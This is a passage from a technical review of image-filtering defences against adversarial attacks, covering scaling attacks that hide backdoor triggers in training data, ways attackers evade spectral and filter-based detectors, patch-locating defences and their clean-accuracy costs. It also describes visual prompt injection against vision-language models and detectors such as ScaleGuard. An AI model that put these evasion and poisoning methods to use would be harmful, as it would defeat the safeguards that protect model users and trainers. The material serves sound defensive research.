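A square of 225 pixels covers 0.45% of a 224-by-224 image. If nearest-neighbour scaling reduced that image from 896 by 896, the attacker altered only 0.03% of the original. The clean filter compares images at the original size.

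Suppose the filter changes each pixel it treats in a clean picture by about 10 brightness steps, giving a PSNR of 40 dB between the picture and its filtered copy. Hiding a black square in a grey area of value 120 lowers the PSNR to 38 dB, while hiding an unrelated picture that differs by about 80 steps lowers it to 22 dB. The 2 dB drop caused by the square is much smaller than the variation among clean pictures. A smooth clean picture that changes by 5 steps has a PSNR of 46 dB and a busy one that changes by 20 steps has a PSNR of 34 dB, so no threshold can separate the picture with the square from clean ones.

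Scoring each tile separately makes the square easier to detect. The square fills 12% of a 44-by-44 tile, and with the same numbers that tile scores 16 dB while the others score 28 dB. But a clean photograph of a smooth sky above dense leaves also has tiles with very different scores. The threshold has to allow for such photographs to keep false alarms at 1%, which probably explains many of the missed attacks.

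The patch-clean filter fails on global modification because every tile matches badly, so the worst match no longer stands out. The targeted version still works, presumably because an unrelated hidden picture differs more from the visible one in some places than in others.

### Removing a trigger without detecting it

The selective median filter treats every pixel that the resizing step reads in the same way, whether the attacker has altered 225 of them or all 50,176. It can therefore erase a small square even when a detector that uses the same filter, which has to classify the image as a whole, performs no better than chance.

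The tile-based results are indirect evidence that the filter does this, since D and D′ would match inside the square if the filter had left it unchanged. Direct evidence is scarcer, because the 2023 tests used the filters only to detect attacks, and the selective median filter's high recovery rates come from tests of attacks that replaced the whole image.

Small hidden squares are particularly dangerous in training data because they can conceal a backdoor attack. Such an attack makes the model give a chosen label to any picture with a certain mark, or trigger, which someone checking the training data might otherwise notice. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used a scaling attack to hide the trigger, a black square that appeared only after resizing. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 256 by 256 pixels and let TensorFlow shrink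 them back to 32 by 32. With the square in 5% of the training pictures, the backdoor worked almost every time, and hiding the square did not weaken it.

They then tried two detectors that Xiao and colleagues had suggested. Both shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. One compares histograms, which count the pixels of each brightness, and the other compares how far pixels of each brightness lie from the centre. Both failed on the hidden squares, again because the change is too small relative to the whole picture, according to Quiring and Rieck. So the problem comes from scoring the whole picture at once and isn't specific to the median filter.

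When the attacker blended a faint second picture into the whole training image, the histogram method caught 94.5% of these images with 1% false alarms, against 48.2% for the other method. But adjusting the hidden picture's histogram to match the visible picture's lowered the detection rate significantly and made the attack only slightly less successful.

A detector that misses some poisoned pictures may leave enough to do harm. In a 2023 test by Quiring and colleagues, a square in 1% of the training pictures was enough for the backdoor to work 68% of the time. Suppose 5% of 40,000 training pictures contain a hidden square, and the peak-spectrum method catches 81% of them. Once those are removed, about 380 poisoned pictures remain, or about 1% of the training set. This estimate is rough because the 81% comes from larger photographs, but it shows why a defender should filter the training data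 as well as scan it.

False alarms are the greater difficulty with uploads. If one upload in a thousand contains a hidden square, the peak-spectrum method raises about 13 false alarms for each attack it catches. A removal filter raises none, but it alters every clean picture. Quiring and colleagues recommend using both, since removal blocks attacks and detection can help trace the attackers.

### Hiding the peaks

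The peak-based methods did best in the ordinary tests, but an attacker who knows about them can hide the peaks. To evade the peak-spectrum method, Quiring and colleagues scaled down the spectrum around the expected peak positions and converted it back into an image. These tests used about twice as many attack images as clean ones, so their accuracy figures are not comparable with those above, but the share of attacks caught can still be calculated.

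With a factor of 0.4, the share of hidden squares caught fell from 81% to 47%, and with 0.2 it fell to 23%. The backdoor still worked 77% of the time, and the altered pictures' average similarity to the originals was at least 34 dB. The method worked less well for hiding a whole picture. With a factor of 0.2, the detector still caught about 45% of these attacks, and the average similarity fell from 23 to 18 dB.

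The peak-distance method is easier to fool. The attacker adds a false peak at the corners of each part of the spectrum, so the strongest point is no longer in the position the detector relies on. Even the weakest false peaks in the test hid nearly all the squares and more than half of the whole pictures, though they also made the pictures darker and flatter.

Ordinary JPEG compression weakens detection too. At quality 50, the peak-spectrum method caught about 57% of hidden squares, while the backdoor still worked 74% of the time. A website that recompresses uploads before checking them could weaken detection in this way without any effort by the attacker.

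Quiring and colleagues expect the filter-based detectors to withstand an adaptive attacker, because getting past the filter makes the attack visible. This argument is sound for global modification, but it rests on their earlier tests of the filters, and they did not attack the detectors. For local modification, they note that an attacker could spread a trigger over several tiles so that no single tile stands out.

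They therefore advise combining the two kinds of detector. Used together on local attacks, with an alarm from either one counting as a detection, the peak-spectrum method and the targeted filter caught 86% of attacks with 2.0% false alarms. The peak-spectrum method alone caught about 85% at a similar false-alarm rate, so the combination adds almost nothing unless the attacker adapts by hiding the peaks. In that case, only the targeted filter can still detect the attack, and it misses nearly half of the hidden squares.

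In a majority vote among the two peak-based methods and the targeted filter, an attack that evades both peak-based methods passes even if the filter detects it. Acting on any single alarm is safer but produces more false alarms.

### Decamouflage and newer detectors

Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, had already combined three detectors by majority vote. One shrinks and re-enlarges the picture, one applies a minimum filter and one counts bright points in the spectrum. The clean filter removes the hidden picture, whereas the minimum filter makes it more visible. They set the thresholds on one image collection and tested them on another, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attack pictures. The minimum filter with SSIM was 99.3% accurate, and the majority vote was 99.9% accurate. With thresholds set from clean pictures alone, the figures were 99.2% and 99.8%.

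All these attacks hid a whole picture. The methods did worse in the 2023 comparison, where the minimum filter with SSIM was 85% accurate on global attacks and 50% on local ones. The point-counting method scored exactly 50% on global attacks with no false alarms, so it must have missed every attack. A difference in picture sizes or software seems a more likely cause than the one Quiring and colleagues give, which is that clean pictures can also have several peaks. That would cause false alarms, not missed attacks.

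PSNR is calculated from the mean squared error, so any threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other. Kim and colleagues therefore cannot be right to recommend the mean squared error over PSNR. Quiring and colleagues suspect the mistake came from a programming error in which numbers grew too large for their data type.

Recent detectors are mostly for vision-language models. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores without training a new model. The first measures how an image's energy divides between coarse and fine detail and how evenly it spreads over the spectrum. The second compares the model's internal representation of the image with the average for randomly masked copies, and measures whether the difference resembles those produced by a few known attacks. The method targets images that carry hidden instructions or get a model to break its safety rules.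 Zhong and colleagues expect such attacks to reduce fine detail, whereas a scaling attack adds it, so the first score may need a different threshold for scaling attacks.

ScaleGuard, the detector in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, makes nine smaller copies of a picture, using three resizing methods at three sizes each. It rejects the picture if a model consistently reads text in the copies that it does not read at full size. Zeeshan and Satti had proposed checks of this kind in 2025 but did not test them. A short hidden instruction may change the readable text completely even if it covers little of the picture, so comparing the text should catch instructions that whole-image scores miss.

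ScaleGuard rejected 28 of 70 attack pictures, which lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 24%. It rejected none of 70 clean pictures, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. The researchers then retrained the attack once on pictures that had got past the detector. The new attack succeeded on 17 of 40 pictures without ScaleGuard and on 6 with it. Each check requires a model to read ten versions of the picture, which takes far more computation than a median filter. The researchers did not test ScaleGuard on scaling attacks that alter only the pixels a resizing step reads.

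## Finding the altered region and filtering only there

A defender against a scaling attack can use the resizing method to work out which pixels to repair. A sticker or a stray pixel can be anywhere, so a program has to search the image for the altered region before repairing it. These two steps fail in different ways.

### What each kind of error does

If the program misses the patch, the model receives the attack intact, and if it marks an unaltered region, the repair erases real content. These false alarms can occur on any clean picture, and a program that looks for whatever stands out will often mark the main object.

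Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, ran the LaVAN attack against a defence that was given the patch's position and one that had to find it. LaVAN computes a patch for one particular picture and position. The table shows the percentage of attacked ImageNet pictures that each defence recovered for a VGG-19 classifier when the attacker would accept any wrong label.

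| Patch, share of picture | Position known | Position unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.0 | 63.0 |
| 5% | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| 10% | 88.0 | 30.1 |
| 25% | 68.5 | 13.6 |

The two defences also repaired the region differently, but for small patches most of the gap must come from how well they located it, since blanking out 2% of a picture does little harm. When the attack instead had to produce a chosen label with 90% confidence, the second defence recovered 98.0% of pictures with a 2% patch, because a more forceful attack leaves a clearer trace. Filters applied to the whole image, by contrast, most easily undo attacks that stop as soon as the label flips.

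On clean pictures, the search for a patch that wasn't there lowered VGG-19's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%.

### Repairing a region whose position is known

A small median filter cannot remove a large patch, even if the patch's exact location is known. Applying the filter only inside the patch leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, but each window there still contains mostly patch pixels. Removing a plain patch of 42 by 42 pixels, which covers 2% of a 299-by-299 picture, would require a 61-by-61 window.

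Leaving the marked pixels out of the window, as the selective median filter does against scaling attacks, is more efficient. The window then only has to reach past the edge of the patch, and 43 by 43 is just large enough. Either way, the new values near the centre come from more than 20 pixels away, so the repair produces a smooth area in the surrounding colours and recovers no detail.

Blanking out is simpler still. The program paints the region in one colour, usually black or the average colour of the training pictures. In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy after blanking out patches whose exact position was known. With patches covering 2% of each ImageNet picture, accuracy was 81.4%, against 81.6% on clean pictures. With patches covering 9% of each aerial photograph, it was 87.8%, against 92.9%, partly because a larger patch is more likely to hide details the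 model needs.

Inpainting fills the hole from its surroundings. The method Hayes used, which Alexandru Telea developed in 2004, starts at the edge and works inwards. Each new pixel u is a weighted average of predictions from the known pixels v near it:

I(u) = Σ w(u, v) · [ I(v) + ∇I(v) · (u − v) ] / Σ w(u, v)

The gradient ∇I(v) is the rate at which brightness changes around v. It lets the formula continue a shadow or a slope into the hole instead of stopping it at the edge. Filling a 2% patch took about 6 milliseconds.

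A generative model trained to complete pictures can go further and fill the region with plausible shapes and texture. The blanking results suggest this could add about 0.2 percentage points for the small ImageNet patches and 5 for the larger aerial ones, if the filled picture did as well as a clean one. The fill may not match what the patch covered, though, and the model gives the attacker another network to target.

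### Looking for strong gradients

Patches usually contain fine, high-contrast patterns, with sharp changes from one pixel to the next. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, use this as the clue. Their program measures the gradient at each pixel,

‖∇x(a, b)‖ = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

where a and b are the two directions in the picture, and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. It then divides this map g into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets every block with an average of 0.1 or less to zero, so that isolated edges don't count. The repair is a multiplication:

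T(x) = x · (1 − λ · g(x)), with λ · g(x) limited to between 0 and 1

Despite its name, the method darkens pixels instead of averaging them. At λ = 2.3, a pixel with a gradient of 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and any pixel with a gradient above about 0.43 turns black.

The researchers tested the defence on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the Inception v3 classifier. They placed LaVAN patches near the image border, where the patches were unlikely to cover the object. The table shows percentage accuracy against attackers who did not know about the defence.

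| Defence | Clean | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Local gradients smoothing, λ = 2.3 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| Local gradients smoothing, λ = 1.5 | 72.7 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 55.7 |
| Saliency method of Hayes | 52.8 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 64.6 |
| Median, 3×3, whole image | 70.6 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral, 5×5, whole image | 65.7 | 61.5 | 58.7 | 55.6 |
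| Gaussian, 5×5, whole image | 61.8 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 55.3 |

The plain median did surprisingly well for a filter that leaves the patch in place. These patches evidently depended on their fine pattern, which the filter scrambles. An attacker who knows the median is in use can choose a pattern that still works after filtering. When Naseer and colleagues ran such an attack with 42×42 patches on 1,000 pictures, it succeeded 75% of the time against the median and 88% of the time with no defence.

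Their own method held the same kind of attack to 18%. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, showed that this resistance depended on attackers ignoring the defence. When they did, accuracy was 78%, 75% and 71% for the three patch sizes, close to the original results. Accuracy fell to 14%, 5% and 3% when attackers took the defence into account, even though they could only use the corners of the picture.

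The two tests differ in how the attack accounts for the filter. An attack program traces the model's error backwards to calculate how each pixel should change. In Naseer and colleagues' test, this calculation treated the filter as if it left the picture unchanged, which is badly wrong for a filter that turns much of the patch black. Chiang and colleagues traced the error through the filter's multiplication step, which gave enough information to guide the attack even though the thresholding step still gave none that was usable. Their attack also counted any wrong label as a success, while the earlier one had to produce a particular label, so the better method doesn't fully explain the gap in results.

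Adversarial patches usually have strong gradients, but they don't need them. In *Enhanced Local Gradient Smoothing*, Cheng and Wang (2022) started the attack from a picture resembling the target label instead of from random noise. The finished patch had much weaker gradients and was better by the attack's own measure.

Cheng and Wang also tried to reduce false alarms by darkening only pixels that have strong gradients and matter to the model's decision. On VGG16 with λ = 3.5, this raised clean accuracy from 64.3% to 68.2%, and accuracy under 42×42 patches from 62.3% to 66.5%. On Inception v3 it made almost no difference. They report that their method withstands an attacker who knows about it, but their evidence is weak. Their retrained attack got stuck and set the patch to zero, and it failed in the same way against the original method, which Chiang and colleagues had already broken. They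 were training one patch to work on many pictures, which is harder than making a new patch for each.

### Using the model's own saliency map

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel influences the model's decision. Hayes observed that the influential pixels are spread fairly thinly in a natural image but cluster on the patch in an attacked one. The defence computes the map, selects the pixels above a threshold, fills small holes in the selection, discards small regions and blanks out the regions that remain.

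The saliency row in the table above shows the effect of false alarms. The classifier was right on 67.7% of pictures with a small patch but only 52.8% of pictures without one. The program removes the patch if there is one, and otherwise removes the next most influential thing, which is usually the object being classified. *Jujutsu* (2021), a later patch defence, makes the same criticism of methods that rely on saliency thresholds.

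The method also fails against attackers who know how it works. Chiang and colleagues lowered its accuracy from 56% to 13% with 42×42 patches, and from 45% to 5% with 60×60 patches. Hayes had already shown that attackers could evade it more simply by spreading the same number of altered pixels over a wider area, so that they no longer formed a dense region. With 2% of the pixels altered, the defence recovered 98.0% of pictures when those pixels formed a solid patch, 91.2% when they lay within an area covering 5% of the picture, 29.9% when that area was 25%, and 4.6% when they could lie anywhere.

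This turns the patch into scattered pixels, which a median filter handles well. Even when the altered pixels all lie within a quarter of the picture, at a density of 8%, a 3×3 median fails in only about 0.03% of windows there. Running both defences would therefore close the gap that Hayes opened, but clean accuracy would suffer the losses from both. An attacker who knew of both would look for a density between that of scattered pixels and that of a solid patch. If 2% of the pixels are altered and packed into 5% of the picture, the density there is 40% and the median fails in about 27% of windows.

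### Training a detector

PatchZero replaces these hand-made clues with a neural network that estimates the probability that an attacker has altered each pixel. It marks the pixels with a probability above 50%, expands the marked area by a few pixels to cover the border, and fills it with the average colour of the training images. The classifier that then receives the image needs no retraining.

The researchers train the detector in two stages, starting with patches designed to fool only the classifier. Once the detector finds those reliably, they switch to patches designed to fool both the classifier and the detector, making new ones at every step as the detector changes. Starting with the second kind doesn't work well, because an untrained detector is a misleading guide for optimising the patches.

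The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet with 2% patches in random positions. The three attacks are well-known dense attacks confined to a rectangle. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps to raise the model's error, and AutoPGD adjusts the step size as it goes.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoPGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 14.4 | 9.4 | 49.6 |
| Blanking, exact position known | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
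| PatchZero, attacker unaware | 81.5 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| PatchZero, attacker aware | 81.5 | 55.5 | 70.0 | – |

This is far better than the earlier locators did under an adaptive attack, and the defence loses almost no accuracy on clean pictures. The aware attacker still cut accuracy by 26 points. The PGD column is also the most trustworthy, because the AutoPGD test let the attacker change each value by only 30% of the full range, and a real sticker has no such limit. The paper gives no figure for an aware Carlini–Wagner attack, which would have been informative because that attack's patches are fainter and the researchers found them the hardest to defend against. The researchers also ran the aware attacks themselves, with 100 steps each, so a more determined attacker might do better.

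On the aerial photographs, with patches covering 9% of the picture, accuracy was 3.0% without a defence. With the defence, it was 87.5% when the PGD attacker ignored the detector and 81.2% when the attacker took it into account. The detector found 99.8% of the altered pixels in the first case and 98.8% in the second. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, it therefore missed an average of about 12 pixels in the first case and 71 in the second. Xu, Xiao and colleagues found that such remnants, mostly at the patch's border, can affect the label. The detector wrongly flagged about one pixel for every three clean pictures.

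Training the detector against aware attackers slightly reduces the classifier's accuracy on simple PGD patches. The classifier reached 81.1% with a detector trained only on those patches, compared with 75.6% with the detector trained in two stages. The detector can still miss a patch whose texture resembles the background, and even perfect detection doesn't help when the patch covers the object.

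### An adaptive median inside the model

*Filtered-ViT* (November 2025) makes no firm decision about where the patch is. It computes a weighted vector median at every pixel, with weights meant to reduce the influence of corrupted pixels. For pixel i and a window of size s, the new colour is

x̂ᵢ = the colour z that minimises Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ‖z − xⱼ‖

wᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/σc²) · exp(−‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²/σp²) · (1 + λaⱼ)

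The first factor favours pixels of similar colour, the second favours nearby positions p, and the third favours pixels with high model attention aⱼ, which lies between 0 and 1. Unlike the ordinary vector median, z can be a colour that no pixel in the window had. The program does this with windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels and mixes the three results, giving most weight to the window whose pixels best match its median.

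The filtered picture then goes through derandomised smoothing. A vision transformer classifies many copies of the picture, each showing only a narrow strip or small block, and the most common label becomes the prediction. A small patch appears in only a few of the copies. Smoothed-ViT, an earlier defence, does the same without the filter, so comparing the two gives an idea of what the filter adds. The tests use LaVAN patches in the corners of ImageNet pictures, and the figures are percentages.

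| Patches | Filtered-ViT, clean | Filtered-ViT, attacked | Smoothed-ViT, clean | Smoothed-ViT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 85.1 | 53.2 | 77.8 | 43.8 |
| Four of 1% | 79.8 | 46.3 | 63.3 | 31.2 |
| One of 2% | 77.4 | 46.7 | 74.3 | 40.1 |
| One of 4% | 67.5 | 36.7 | 64.7 | 35.3 |

The filter's advantage is 15 points with four small patches but only 1.4 points with one large patch of the same total area, because a smaller share of the large patch's pixels have a clean pixel in their 7×7 window. In a 224-by-224 picture, a 1% patch measures about 22 by 22 pixels, and more than half of its pixels have no clean pixel in their window. In a 4% patch, about three quarters have none. The filter can smooth the pattern inside such a patch, much as the plain 3×3 median did, but it can't replace the patch with its surroundings.

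Removing the colour factor lowered accuracy under attack by 4.8 points, and removing the attention factor lowered it by 3.4, so both helped against these patches. Using only the 5×5 window lowered it by 6.1 points. Both factors may still work against the defence in some ways. Inside a patch, the colour factor favours other patch pixels, for the same reason that a bilateral filter preserves a white dot. The attention factor favours the region the model attends to, which in an attacked picture may well be the patch.

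The paper defines clean accuracy as accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it cannot depend on how many patches an attacker would have added. Yet the reported values range from 85.1% to 67.5%, and the paper doesn't explain why. There is therefore no single figure to compare with an undefended model.

The paper counts an image as correctly classified under attack only if the right label wins the vote by a margin that allows for every copy a patch could touch. In derandomised smoothing alone, this margin proves that the patch cannot change the winning label. When the image is filtered first, the patch also affects pixels up to three steps outside it, and through the attention map it could affect the weights anywhere in the picture. The paper does not prove that the margin is still large enough, and it reports no test against an attacker who knows of the filter.

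### Altering the regions that matter least

Pixel deflection looks for the region to protect rather than the region that was altered. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) reasoned that dense attacks change pixels all over the image, while a classifier depends mainly on the object. Disturbing the background can therefore destroy part of the attack while leaving the important content alone.

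The program picks a pixel at random and looks up its value on a map of the regions that matter to the model, scaled from 0 to 1. If the value is lower than a random number between 0 and 1, the program replaces the pixel with a random one from a small window around it. It repeats this 100 times and then removes noise from the whole picture. The map combines the five most likely labels, each weighted half as much as the one before, because an attack usually changes the model's first choice but leaves most of its other top choices in place.

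On images that ResNet-50 had originally labelled correctly, the defence kept 98.3% of clean labels. It raised accuracy from 4.8% to 92.7% under a Carlini–Wagner attack and from 20.0% to 79.9% under FGSM. Averaged over six attacks, accuracy was 87.5% when the defence copied a random neighbour and 72.3% when it used the window's mean.

The map contributed little. Without the final noise removal, using the map to choose pixels, instead of choosing them from anywhere in the picture, raised the share of repaired labels from 88.0% to 91.2% for iterative FGSM and from 73.5% to 74.6% for FGSM, and made no difference for DeepFool. The program changes only about 0.1% of the pixels, so nearly all of the attack remains when the noise removal begins. Changing so few pixels can work only because several of these attacks stop just past the boundary between two labels. When FGSM altered the image more, accuracy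 after the defence dropped to 61.5%.

None of the attackers in these tests knew of the defence. Prakash and colleagues relied on attackers being unable to backpropagate errors through a random swap of pixels. But the swap leaves 99.9% of the pixels unchanged, so an attacker hardly needs to model it. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used existing techniques to get past the defence and reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

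### Restoring a single pixel

With a single altered pixel, repair is trivial, since any of its neighbours will usually do as a replacement. Only the locating is difficult. Morshed and colleagues, in their 2026 review of one-pixel attacks, describe several methods that do both:

| Method | Test pictures | Reported result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select suspect areas, then apply a denoising network | CIFAR-10 | 98.6% of attacks undone | May alter genuine detail |
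| Recover the picture by numerical optimisation | CIFAR-10, MNIST | 98.7% accuracy restored | Needs tuning by hand |
| Compare difference maps and rebuild in three stages | CIFAR-10 | 92% accuracy | – |

The review lists altering clean images as a limitation of the first method but also lists leaving them intact as a notable result, so the method's effect on clean images is unclear. The figures also come from separate studies with different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

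Other methods only detect attacks. One uses a network trained to reproduce normal tissue images and flags any image it reproduces badly. It caught every attack on a set of breast-cancer slides but also flagged harmless blemishes. Another, tested on MNIST, searches every pixel and detects more than 99% of attacks, but it takes a lot of computation.

Almost all of this evidence comes from tiny pictures, where the threat is also greatest. Early one-pixel attacks succeeded on up to 68% of CIFAR-10 pictures but only about 16% of ImageNet pictures. In one study that the review covers, 79% of attacks on CIFAR-10 hit a region of high saliency, such as an edge or the outline of an object. Saliency is therefore a useful clue for finding the altered pixel. But because attacks favour these regions, pixel deflection would tend to leave that pixel unchanged, and a median filter must often be applied at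 an edge, where its guarantee is weakest.

Morshed and colleagues mention no tests of these restoration methods against an attacker who knows about them. Such an attacker could choose a less conspicuous colour so that the locator misses the pixel. A plain 3×3 median filter is much harder to evade because it replaces the pixel whatever its colour. The reason to locate single pixels is therefore to preserve detail in the unaltered parts of the image.

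### Masking with a proof

Some defences don't need to locate the patch. *PatchCleanser* (2021) moves a mask large enough to hide the whole patch across the picture and classifies each masked copy, so at least one copy contains no trace of the patch. If all the copies get the same label, the program accepts it. Otherwise, it adds a second mask to each copy with a minority label and accepts that label only if it stays the same wherever the second mask is placed. If a model labels a clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, no patch that fits under the mask can change the result, whatever the attacker knows.

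In tests on ImageNet by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, PatchCleanser was 80.5% accurate on clean pictures and 64% to 73% accurate under the three attacks in which the attacker did not know of the defence. PatchZero did better on all three but fell to 55.5% when the PGD attacker knew of it. These are all measured accuracies, and the share of pictures for which PatchCleanser's robustness is proven may be lower. PatchCleanser is also slower because it classifies many masked copies of each picture. It took 758 minutes to classify the 50,000 validation pictures, compared with 12 minutes for PatchZero and 8 with no defence.

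The first proofs of robustness to patches, which Chiang and colleagues introduced in 2020, were much weaker. They trained a network while calculating the full range of outputs that any patch could cause. On CIFAR-10, their method classified 47.8% of unaltered images correctly and could guarantee the right label for 30.3% of images against any 5×5 patch. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

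PatchCleanser works with ordinary classifiers, but the defender must estimate the patch's size in advance, and larger masks hide more of the object. A mask sized for one patch also gives no guarantee against several patches in different corners, a problem *Filtered-ViT* aims to solve.

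## What filtering costs on clean images

Filtering lowers accuracy on clean images because it removes detail the model needs and produces images unlike those in its training data. Further training can reduce the second problem but can't restore the missing detail.

### Lost detail and unfamiliar pictures

A median filter removes thin lines and small objects first, because they fill less than half of its window. Texture fades more gradually. If a surface's grain varies at random from pixel to pixel, a 3×3 median leaves about 41% of the grain's contrast and a 5×5 median about 25%. Regular patterns can invert. A 3×3 median turns one-pixel-wide black stripes white and the white stripes between them black, because a window centred on a black pixel holds six white ones, and vice versa.

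*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that vision models rely heavily on texture, which makes them sensitive to blur. It also cites a comparison of 84 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in which the design of the image encoder strongly affected this sensitivity. The paper hypothesises that models that process an image in tiles at several scales may lose less to blur than models with a fixed input size.

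The same filter can lower one model's accuracy more than another's because models differ in how well they handle unfamiliar pictures. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) applied a 5×5 median filter to the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. DenseNet-121 and VGG19 started within half a point of each other, but DenseNet-121 lost 13.4 points and VGG19 lost 20.4. The filtered pictures still held enough information for DenseNet-121 to label 61% correctly, so about seven points of VGG19's loss come from how that model handles filtered pictures.

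### Why small images lose more

A 3×3 window on a 32-pixel image covers the same share of the picture as a 21×21 window on a 224-pixel one. Suppose a picture shows a horse whose legs are each 1/32 of the picture's width. A 3×3 median deletes the legs at 32 pixels, where each is one pixel wide, but preserves them at 224 pixels, where each is seven pixels wide.

In feature-squeezing tests by Xu and colleagues, a 2×2 median filter doubled the error rate on the small images of CIFAR-10, from 5.2% to 10.7%, but raised it by only a seventh on the larger images of ImageNet. Content matters as well as size. MNIST images are only 28 pixels wide, yet a 3×3 median filter raised the error rate there by only half a percentage point, presumably because the handwritten digits have thick strokes on a plain background.

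### Losses by filter and window

The table shows accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, in per cent. The tests used different samples, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Filter | Classifier | Unfiltered | Filtered | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2×2 | MobileNet | 69.7 | 65.4 | 4.3 | Xu and colleagues |
| Median, 3×3 | MobileNet | 69.7 | 62.1 | 7.6 | Xu and colleagues |
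| Median, 3×3 | ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.0 | 3.7 | Giulivi and colleagues |
| Median, 3×3 | Inception v3 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 5.0 | Naseer and colleagues |
| Median, 5×5 | ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 61.3 | 14.9 | *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* |
| Median, 5×5 | VGG19 | 74.2 | 53.9 | 20.4 | *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* |
| Bilateral, 5×5 | Inception v3 | 75.6 | 65.7 | 9.9 | Naseer and colleagues |
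| Gaussian, 5×5 | Inception v3 | 75.6 | 61.8 | 13.8 | Naseer and colleagues |

On ResNet-50, enlarging the median filter from 3×3 to 5×5 roughly quadruples the loss on clean images. A defender who expects only scattered adversarial pixels rarely needs the larger window, so it is usually not worth the extra loss.

The defence in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) blurs each picture with a mean filter, then sharpens it with a generative network. ResNet-50 labelled 75.3% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly with a 3×5 window, 70.7% with a 5×5 window and 68.3% with a 7×7 window, so even a network trained to undo blur could not recover everything the larger windows removed. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that here made dense changes, accuracy was 67.6%, 68.5% and 66.8% for the three windows. Compared with the 3×5 window, the 5×5 window raised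 accuracy on attacked pictures by 0.9 points but lowered it on clean ones by 4.6 points.

### Two early reports of harmless filtering

In 2017 Google Brain organised a competition in which teams' defences faced other teams' attacks on ImageNet-style pictures. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) includes an account by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth among the defences. He put a 2×2 median filter in front of several adversarially trained models and averaged their predictions. Against attacks designed for the same models without a filter, the filter cut the error rate of his full set of models from 100% to 39%.

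Berdibekov writes that the filter does not harm accuracy on clean pictures, citing his experiments, but his tables cover only attacked pictures. Some of these results suggest that the filter did reduce accuracy. Attacks designed for the ordinary model Inception v3 rarely fooled the adversarially trained models, so for those models these pictures are the closest to clean ones in his tables. With the filter, the error rates of three such models rose from 20.6% to 21.9%, from 15.6% to 21.9% and from 10.6% to 13.1%. His percentages are all multiples of 1/160, which suggests a sample of only 160 pictures, so the smallest rise would amount to two pictures.

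In the other report, *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (April 2017), Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran added random black and white noise to 100 ImageNet pictures until Google's commercial service returned only unrelated labels, which took an average noise density of 14%. After they removed the noise with a weighted-average filter, the service gave "mostly the same outputs" as for the originals. It also detected faces and read text that it had missed in the noisy images.

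Hosseini and colleagues did not filter any clean pictures, and they don't report how many labels changed. The filter probably did little harm of its own, since the restored pictures had gone through both noise and filtering. But the result concerns random noise, and "mostly" is too vague to convert into a loss in percentage points.

### Text, charts and medical images

Filtering harms a model's ability to read text more than its ability to recognise objects, because letters consist of thin strokes. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) smooth each picture with an edge-preserving filter, then shift, rotate or rescale it slightly. They tested this and other defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open vision-language model. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and TextVQA contains questions that require reading text in them. The table shows the change in accuracy on clean pictures,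 in percentage points.

| Defence | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the colours | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Total variation denoising | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| SmoothShift | −0.7 | −2.8 |
| AdPO (model retrained for robustness) | −2.8 | −13.1 |
| R-LLaVA-G (model retrained for robustness) | −7.9 | −23.4 |

SmoothShift lowers performance on the reading test four times as much, although part of that drop may come from the shift rather than the smoothing. The two retrained models lost far more, so a filter can still be the less damaging defence where reading matters.

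Samandarov, Ismoiljonov and colleagues (2026), in *Whispering to a Blackbox*, applied standard filters to 300,000 artificially degraded text images before passing them to EasyOCR, a text-recognition program. The character error rate (character mistakes divided by text length) was 0.772 without a filter and 0.785 to 0.790 with bilateral filters of three strengths. The images already had blur and noise, and EasyOCR was failing on most characters, so the test is weak evidence about crisp text. Sharpening raised the error rate about as much as smoothing did, which suggests that any unfamiliar processing can increase errors.

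*CHAOS* (2025) reports that even mild distortions of charts, often nearly invisible to people, lowered models' scores by at least 4%. That figure doesn't measure the effect of a defensive filter, but a median filter can delete gridlines and small labels, so filters need separate testing with models that read charts.

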